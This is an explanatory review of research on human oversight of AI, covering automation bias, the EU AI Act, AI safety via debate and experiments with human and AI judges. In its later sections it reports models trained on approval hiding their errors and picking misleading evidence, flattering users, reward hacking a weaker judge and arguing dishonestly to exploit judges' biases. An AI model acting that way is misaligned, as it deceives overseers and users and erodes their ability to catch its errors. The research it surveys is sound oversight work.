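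| Conditions in the experiment | Performance relative to the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and only the third is clearly different from zero. No study randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

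Feedback can also fail if people interpret it through the AI's own judgements. DHInsights, a publication on digital health, reports experiments in which an AI system classified imaginary patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all were equally sensitive. Doctors who treated the patients and saw who recovered were still misled by the classification. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

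These comparisons measure average accuracy. A supervisor who slightly lowers it could still be worth having if they prevent the few errors that would do enormous harm. The experiments provide little evidence about that because they seldom include such errors.

### Warnings, explanations, training and accountability

Warning people that a system can be wrong seems to help a little. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong. Noticing that a system makes errors is easier than identifying which of its answers are wrong.

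Explaining an automated aid's reasoning has had mixed results. One study in Goddard's review found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when they understood how it reasoned. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The pattern in Berger's reanalysis suggests this is because people who never learn whether the AI was right can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. With feedback, they can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors.

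The evidence on training is contradictory. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. According to Goddard, another study from the same field implied that training had no effect on automation bias, though it more clearly reduced complacency. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that training, prompts to verify and exposure to the system's failures have all had little success.

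Accountability has somewhat better support. In two studies that Goddard reviewed, making people answerable for their decisions made them more vigilant and reduced their errors. In a third, the experimenters' instructions about accountability made no difference, but participants who felt accountable made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, but it may also be more common among people who are already careful.

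Some changes to the system also look useful. Studies in the same review found that people relied on advice more appropriately when the system gave an up-to-date confidence level with each recommendation, and that they followed wrong advice less when that advice was less prominent on the screen. Adding a second person looks less promising. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

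### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why it singles out this one.

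The requirement has a practical weakness. The duty to make awareness possible falls on the provider, which develops the system, but the bias occurs at the organisation that uses it, where workload, training and management all affect the bias. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but the Act gives it no specific duty about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias would be hard to prove in court, since many decisions have no agreed correct answer to judge the supervisor against. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research, and that both the provider and the organisation using the system be held responsible.

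A law that focuses on automation bias could also overlook the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A supervisor who knows about the bias might overrule the system more often, both when it is wrong and when it is right.

In 2022, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green objected more broadly to laws of this kind. He argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. His argument depends only on supervisors missing many errors while others believe the supervisors catch most of them. It doesn't depend on people trusting machines more than colleagues, or on any particular bias.

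The first condition is easy to express in numbers. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and f the share of correct answers that the supervisor wrongly changes. The share of final answers that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions. All of the rates are invented for illustration.

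| AI errors | Share of errors corrected | Share of correct answers wrongly changed | AI errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 0.5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 200 | 60% | 0.5% | 80 | 49 | 129 |
| 200 | 60% | 2% | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.5% | 12 | 50 | 62 |

If an automated system made 200 errors, a company that assumed its supervisors would catch 95% of them would expect 10 to remain. If the supervisors caught only 60%, 80 would remain. A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of those would leave 32, but if both reviewers tended to overlook the same errors, the number would stay closer to 80.

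In the third row, wrongly changing just 2% of the correct answers creates more errors than the supervisor removes. In the last row, the AI is so accurate that a supervisor who wrongly changes 0.5% of its correct answers could not reduce total errors, even by catching every error the AI makes. But total errors are the wrong measure if some do much more harm than others. If a missed error could kill someone and an unnecessary intervention only causes a short delay, preventing 8 deaths may justify 50 delays.

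Green's argument is therefore strong where nobody has measured how many errors supervisors catch, but it doesn't show that human oversight is worthless. Experiments on supervisors can't establish whether companies and regulators overestimate detection rates.

In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the arrangement that worked best let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's predictions for those remaining cases barely improved the results. This arrangement works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, which developers can check on familiar cases. If the AI is confidently wrong about something new, or is concealing a problem, nobody will review the cases that matter most.

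Another option is to have one person decide before seeing the AI's answer, and a second person decide whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This avoids anchoring the first person and directs attention to the doubtful cases. But a person still has to do every task in full, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

Organisations that keep a human supervisor can measure how many errors the supervisor catches. Airport security systems insert images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which shows how many each screener misses and makes targets less rare. The managers of an AI system could plant known errors among its outputs in the same way, and record how often supervisors wrongly change correct answers. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or the measured detection rate would be too high. The managers would also need to know the right answers, which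 becomes harder as AI systems take on work their supervisors could not do.

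## Can people judge AI arguments they could not have produced?

People who can't do a task themselves may still be able to judge arguments about it, as jurors do when two expert witnesses disagree. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei based a training method on this idea, called AI safety via debate. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person reads the transcript and picks a winner. Developers train the systems to win, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to expose and that the systems will therefore learn to tell the truth.

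*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of two AIs advising someone on a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point, but can judge both. In an informal test, two people argued about whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal only one pixel. The honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture, until a single pixel could expose the lie.

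Irving and Askell conjectured that debate helps judges above some level of ability and harms those below it, reasoning that debate amplifies whatever abilities the judge already has. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone points out the bias would reach better answers, while one who welcomes misleading evidence would reach worse ones. Irving and Askell offered this only as intuition and warned that even strong judges might fall below the threshold on many questions.

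A simple model shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose a judge starts undecided, and each exchange of arguments multiplies the odds of choosing the true answer by 1.5. After three exchanges the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so the judge is right 77% of the time. If the liar is slightly more convincing and each exchange multiplies the odds by 0.8, the judge is right only 34% of the time after three exchanges, and less often as the debate gets longer.

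Voting has a similar threshold. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* pooled answers from up to 25 online workers on logic problems that provoke belief bias. Majority votes became less accurate as the groups grew, but when the groups included only workers who had done well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, larger groups were more accurate. The workers never exchanged arguments, so the result shows only that pooling judgements can amplify errors.

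### Groups that solve what individuals cannot

The most encouraging psychology for debate comes from the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 70% of groups that discussed the problem. If each member of a five-person group had a 9% chance of finding the answer, and the group always adopted it when somebody did, the success rate would be

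1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

Discussion therefore seems to have led many groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

One possible explanation is Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating the arguments others produce. On this view, people scrutinize other people's reasons more carefully than their own. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this by showing people their own earlier arguments as if they came from someone else. More than half of the participants who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. According to the theory, people are best at evaluating others' arguments, which is all a debate judge has to do.

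Later studies also found that groups did better than individuals, though by a smaller margin than in 1998. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites two comparisons on the selection task, in which success rose from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups, and from 20% to 63%. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* used a problem about stabilising the climate, which 75% of groups and 38% of individuals solved. The rate for pairs was 65%, which was not significantly different from either. No large preregistered replication seems to exist, but gaps of around 40 percentage points can be detected without huge samples, so it is fair to say that the finding held up with a smaller effect.

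This advantage may not extend to the questions that developers most want debate to settle. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, one correct person can win over a mistaken majority when the group shares a way to show that an answer is right. Groups can do this for logic puzzles, but often not for predictions or questions about values. Everyone in these groups also wanted the right answer, whereas one of the two debaters is trying to convince the judge of the wrong one.

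### Repetition, confidence and length

People judge claims partly by features that have nothing to do with truth. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated statements as more likely to be true when they had seen them before. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated this illusory truth effect at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The effect held up in a later preregistered study of 567 people by Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr. On a seven-point truth scale, participants gave repeated statements an average of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect shrank as the delay between showings grew, but was still detectable after a month.

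A dishonest debater could exploit this effect by repeating a false claim, and an honest opponent who quotes the claim to refute it repeats it again. But most of these experiments used isolated trivia statements that nobody challenged. We don't know how much repetition matters when an opponent answers each claim.

Text that is easy to read may seem truer. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported that people were slightly more likely to believe statements printed in colours that stood out clearly from the background. That finding does not seem to have had a large preregistered replication, so it counts as "not tested".

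For AI oversight, the way a text is written probably matters more than its colour. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in AI outputs that sounded assertive. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both studies used realistic AI text, so their results apply more directly to raters than those of the trivia experiments do. Giving both sides of a debate the same number of words can limit the advantage of length, but it is harder to stop one side from sounding more certain.

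### How well do human judges do?

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates have worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters, most of whom belonged to a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models but kept the type of story and the verified quotations.

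Judges in these two studies began with no opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate also works on people who have already made up their minds, using 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

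All four studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges correct after debate | Judges correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
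| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Debate did better in every row except the one with GPT-4, which often repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points. The advantage in the last row could be due to chance, because each condition had only about 100 people. Carro and colleagues did find that accuracy rose significantly in the debate group, from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but barely changed in the consultancy group.

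Judges did much better in the two studies with hidden stories, where a genuine quotation could settle a dispute. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story. They also trained their judges and kept only 21 of the original 30, so the quotations may not explain the whole difference.

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, which real AI systems don't do. A fairer comparison is an adviser that argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model used this way. In Khan and colleagues' study, an AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of questions correctly. People who accepted such a system's answers might therefore have done better than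 those who judged debates, who were right 88% of the time. But accepting every answer gives no protection against a system that lies, which is what debate is meant to provide.

The threshold conjecture is "not tested", because none of these studies measured judges' ability independently and checked whether debate harmed the weaker judges. In the COVID-19 study, strong beliefs did not make debate harmful. Accuracy rose by about seven percentage points both for people with mainstream views (64% to 71%) and for sceptics (62% to 69%).

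Debate reinforced the existing beliefs of some AI judges, as Irving and Askell feared. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies in each panel to hold a true belief about the topic and the rest to hold a false one. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 91% to 97% among the copies with the true belief and lowered it from 11% to 4% among those with the false belief. Several other models became more accurate after reading the debate, whichever belief they were instructed to hold. An AI following instructions is also a poor substitute for a person with a conviction.

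Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups make better judges. People who discussed a debate with one another for a few minutes were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. Unlike in the selection task, discussion didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because nobody in the group could demonstrate the right answer. Majority voting was right 62.5% of the time, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. But individual judges in the same data were right 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate.

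### Can a dishonest debater exploit the judge?

Liu and colleagues tested this with debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias in the judge, using an anchor, a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. Across all four tactics, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

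The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The tactics also helped whichever side used them, so they would favour false claims only if dishonest debaters used them more often or more skilfully. That is plausible, because an honest debater can offer good evidence instead. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a tactic, and those participants were less likely to vote for that side.

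Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the tactics, but the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two. Those two stories may have been easier to judge. Showing each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories.

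Michael and colleagues examined why judges made mistakes in debates between people. The most common problem, found in 46% of the mistakes, was that the honest debater had not used important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. Rhetoric and style contributed to only 8%. More skilled debaters could avoid leaving out important evidence, but their lies would also be harder to catch.

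### What training on approval teaches

Ordinary training with human feedback has no opponent to point out errors. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to check the models' answers. The training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but it made their errors harder to spot. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for questions about a long text and from 30% to 48% for programming problems. Some of the trained models selected evidence misleadingly or wrote programs that were harder to check.

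These results came from particular tasks with tight time limits, and do not seem to have had a large direct replication. But the argument behind them depends very little on psychology, because training will reward answers that only look right whenever raters can't tell them from correct ones.

An AI answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that people had made between AI answers. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%, other things being equal. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with 1,604 people, who rated flattering AI responses as better and trusted the model more. The preference for agreement in the first study is modest, but a model trained on many thousands of comparisons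 can still learn it reliably.

Debate may reduce this problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its real performance fell. When a critic argued against its answers, the judge remained reliable throughout training. The critic could also learn to fool the judge, so the training needed limits on both sides of the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both papers used AI judges, and the same experiment with human judges would be slow and expensive.

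### Does persuasion favour the truth?

Talking with an AI system can change strongly held beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers in conspiracy theories to describe their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo answered it over three rounds of conversation. The study had 2,190 participants. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false.

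The effect has held up in later experiments, although overlapping teams ran most of them. Esther Boissin and colleagues found it in a 2025 study of 955 people, even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the effect doesn't require special trust in machines, and that much of it comes from the arguments themselves.

But arguments can also persuade people of false conclusions. In 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Across three experiments with 2,724 Americans, a version of the model without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and a later conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

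In the largest study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. One possible reason is that models run out of true claims when they have to produce many.

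In all of these studies people heard only one AI system, so the studies are closer to consultancy than to debate. Khan and colleagues compared the two directly, and made the AI advisers and debaters more persuasive by selecting the arguments that an AI model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when advisers were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the true answer more. If the same is true of human judges, a persuasive AI is much less dangerous when an equally persuasive one can reply. Khan and colleagues caution that developers had already trained the models in the study to be honest, which may have made them unusually bad at arguing for false answers.

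### Which of the judges' biases have researchers measured?

Recchia and colleagues argue that two human biases, automation bias and confirmation bias, threaten scalable oversight. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

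Recchia and colleagues attribute the participants' growing confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers to confirmation bias. Some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose that someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the search finds nothing, confidence should rise to

(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.80, or 80%.

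Finding a contradiction should lower confidence to 33%. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 66%. The participants' confidence rose instead, so they were probably making a real error.

Confirmation bias is only one possible explanation for that error. Participants may have overestimated how likely a 20-minute search was to expose a mistake, or failed to recognise a contradiction when they saw one. Some wrote that they had accepted the AI's answer because they found nothing against it. The study could not isolate confirmation bias because it had no group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer. It also had no group that believed the answers came from a person, so it could not show whether participants trusted the answers more because they came from an AI.

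No study has cleanly tested either bias in a full debate. The studies of COVID-19 and little-known technologies come closest for confirmation bias, and in both, debate moved people towards the truth despite their earlier beliefs. But those beliefs were about the topic, whereas Recchia and colleagues are concerned about a judge who already knows which answer a trusted AI system prefers. Debate experiments normally hide the system's preference by presenting both sides as equals. Before the debate, researchers could tell half of the judges which answer the system gave, then measure how often those judges still reject it when it is wrong.
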